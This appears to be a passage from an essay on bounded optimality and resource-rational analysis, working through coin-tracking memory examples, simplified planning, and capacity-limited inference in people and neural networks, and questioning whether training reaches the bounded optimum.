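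For our coins, γ(1 − γ) is 0.24. If the chance that somebody swaps the coins after each toss is slightly higher, at 25 percent, the ideal observer's belief never settles above 60 percent, and one contrary toss is enough to change the best guess. Both the observer and the one-bit memory are right about the next coin 55 percent of the time. The observer's beliefs take many values, but the one-bit memory merges only those that lead to the same guess, so it is a useful coarse version of the ideal one.

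Monte and Said also proved that the best symmetric two-state rule is deterministic even when changes are very rare, and they conclude that bounded memory need not produce the biases Wilson described. But this result covers only two memory states, a special case in which randomness doesn't help even with a fixed coin. A symmetric two-state memory then has an error of 40 percent whether it responds to every contrary toss or to one in a hundred.

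A four-state counter is a better test. Suppose the chance of a swap is 1 percent after each toss. A counter that leaves an end state after 1 contrary toss in 100 has an error of 46 percent, because it usually takes hundreds of tosses to switch its answer. Leaving after every contrary toss reduces the error to 32.0 percent, and leaving after about 40 percent of them reduces it to 30.2 percent. Ignoring some contrary tosses at random still helps in this example, but much less than with a fixed coin.

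### Selective copies

In planning, the best bounded solution can be the ideal one with parts missing. Ho and colleagues (2022) proposed in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* that people plan with a simplified version of a problem. The best simplification maximises the value of the resulting plan minus a penalty for each element included. If overlooking an obstacle would force a four-step detour and the penalty for including it is equivalent to one step, the planner should include it. The planner should leave out an obstacle that never affects the route, however large it is.

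Ho and colleagues had people move through mazes on a screen and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported being more aware of the obstacles that the model included. This is direct evidence that people use a partial world model selected by its effect on decisions, much as Arumugam and Van Roy's agent selected a simplified environment to learn.

It is less clear how people find the right simplification. A maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible simplified versions, and evaluating them all takes more work than planning once with the full maze. Russell and Subramanian made a similar objection to agents that choose the best computation before each decision, since that choice is often harder than the original problem. People may instead rely on easy-to-compute cues that usually identify the relevant obstacles, such as how close an obstacle is to a straight line to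 the goal.

Economic models can also produce a bounded solution that copies only part of the ideal one. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model by Gabaix in which a decision-maker attends to only a few variables, chosen by how much they vary, how much they affect the value of the options, and how much effort attention takes. The decision-maker assumes default values, such as averages, for the rest.

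*A Theory of Learning to Infer* (Dasgupta et al., 2020) applied a capacity limit to the process of inference by training small networks to convert a prior probability and some evidence into a posterior. Such a network learns a mapping that minimises its average error, rather than applying Bayes' rule anew to each question. It therefore becomes accurate on frequent kinds of question and less accurate on rare ones.

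Limited capacity could explain why people sometimes give too little weight to prior probabilities and sometimes too little to new evidence. A network trained mainly on questions where the prior is informative learns to rely on the prior, even when the evidence should dominate. Its answers to frequent questions resemble the ideal ones, but it answers rare questions using a rule fitted to other questions, so those answers are not just less precise versions of the ideal ones.

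Whether a small system specialises also depends on the task. Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, studied an agent in the centre of a 3-by-3 grid, with a goal in one of two possible places. They limited how many bits its internal representation could keep about the situation. When one goal was easier to reach or more frequent, the agent favoured it. When the goals were alike in both respects and on opposite edges, an agent without enough capacity to tell them apart moved towards each goal half the time.

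That hedging comes partly from the distortion measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal policy, which is infinite if the agent rules out a move that the ideal agent sometimes makes. Suppose one of two goals appears 70 percent of the time, and the agent has a single move and no information about which goal it faces. Choosing the two directions 70 and 30 percent of the time minimizes the divergence and succeeds in 58 percent of cases, while always choosing the more frequent direction succeeds in 70 percent. An agent built to imitate the ideal policy as closely as possible can therefore do worse than one built to get the reward.

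### Choosing the costs afterwards

Any behaviour is optimal under some assumption about the resources each strategy uses. An analyst could assume that the observed heuristic uses none and that every alternative uses too many. The fifth step of resource-rational analysis increases this risk, because it lets the analyst revise the assumed limits after seeing where the predictions failed. Lieder and Griffiths also allow the analysis to stop while large discrepancies remain, provided the analyst has made a reasonable attempt to model the constraints accurately.

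The coin example shows how easily this could mislead. Suppose someone's long-run error is 31 percent. That is the limit for a three-state memory, so we could call the person almost perfectly rational, given three states. A four-state counter that responds to every toss has the same error, so we could equally say that the person has four states and uses them poorly. If we also assumed that the brain cannot randomise, the person would seem closer to optimal under the four-state description.

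More data can separate these explanations. The near-optimal three-state memory should often keep its guess through long runs of contrary tosses, while the four-state counter changes its guess within a few. An experimenter could also estimate the person's memory in a different task and keep that estimate fixed. Costs constrain a theory if they are measured independently, or if costs fitted to one task correctly predict behaviour in another.

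Some tests of this kind have succeeded. Dasgupta and colleagues predicted that changing the mix of questions would change which kind of information people underweight, and an experiment confirmed it. Other tests have found behavior that isn't optimal. In the task with moving dots, the rewards and timing determine how much evidence it is best to gather before deciding, and Holmes and Cohen found that people gather more. This clear failure shows that the theory can't fit every result, although an analyst could still try to rescue it by adding a new penalty for errors.

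Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present the approach as a way to generate precise hypotheses. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means that a well-fitting model is not by itself evidence that the mind is optimal.

The problem is less serious for artificial networks, because their designers know the width, the number of weights and the number of operations. It is uncertain whether training finds the best use of them.

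### Whether training gets there

Bounded optimality compares all the programs a machine could run, while gradient descent makes a series of small changes to one network. The definition does not imply that those changes lead to the best program. Lieder and Griffiths make the same point about people, whose heuristics come from evolution and learning, which are also limited. Results described earlier also give reason to doubt that training finds the best program. Some of Shai and colleagues' transformers kept a factored belief for a long time before learning a better one, and Ye and colleagues' overloaded networks stored fewer facts than they had room for.

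Training also optimises a network for the examples it uses. In the table of four-state memories, the counter with the lowest long-run error was worse after 50 tosses than the simple counter that responds to every toss. Training on sequences of 50 tosses would therefore not favour the rule that is best for endless sequences. Whether a network is a poor bounded optimiser depends on the environment and time span it was optimised for.

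There is some evidence that training can find bounded solutions that differ from the ideal one. In *Recurrent neural networks with imperfect memory show confirmation bias*, Maechler, Soni and Stocker (2026) gave networks a task from their experiments on people. Each network saw a series of samples, decided which side of a boundary their average lay on, and then estimated the average. The researchers limited each network's memory by adding noise to every neuron at each step, and trained it only to reduce the error of its estimate.

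An ideal observer would ignore its own earlier decision, because the decision adds no information to the samples. The noisy networks learned to rely on it, which pulled their estimates towards the side they had chosen. They still had smaller errors than a comparison model that had no access to its decision. The decision worked as a compressed record of samples that noise had partly erased. This comparison shows that the record is useful, but not that the networks used it optimally.

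Even a method designed to compute the bounded optimum can fail to reach it. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent choosing among three actions with expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1, each somewhat uncertain. The agent's objective was to maximise expected reward minus a penalty on the information its choice drew from its beliefs. When the penalty was small, the agent tried all three actions, each in proportion to its chance of being best. At moderate penalties, it dropped the worst action and then the middle one. At very high penalties, it chose among all three almost at random.

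The random behaviour cannot be optimal. Always taking the third action uses no information about the particular situation, so it incurs no penalty however heavily information is penalised, and it earns 1 on average, while choosing at random earns 0. The behaviour probably comes from the algorithm, which starts with equal probabilities and runs for a fixed number of rounds. At the highest penalty on information in the simulation, each round makes the best action only about 0.02 percent more likely relative to the worst, so the two would still be almost equally likely after 100 rounds. Someone who saw only the agent's choices might attribute them to a severe limit on information rather than to unfinished optimisation.
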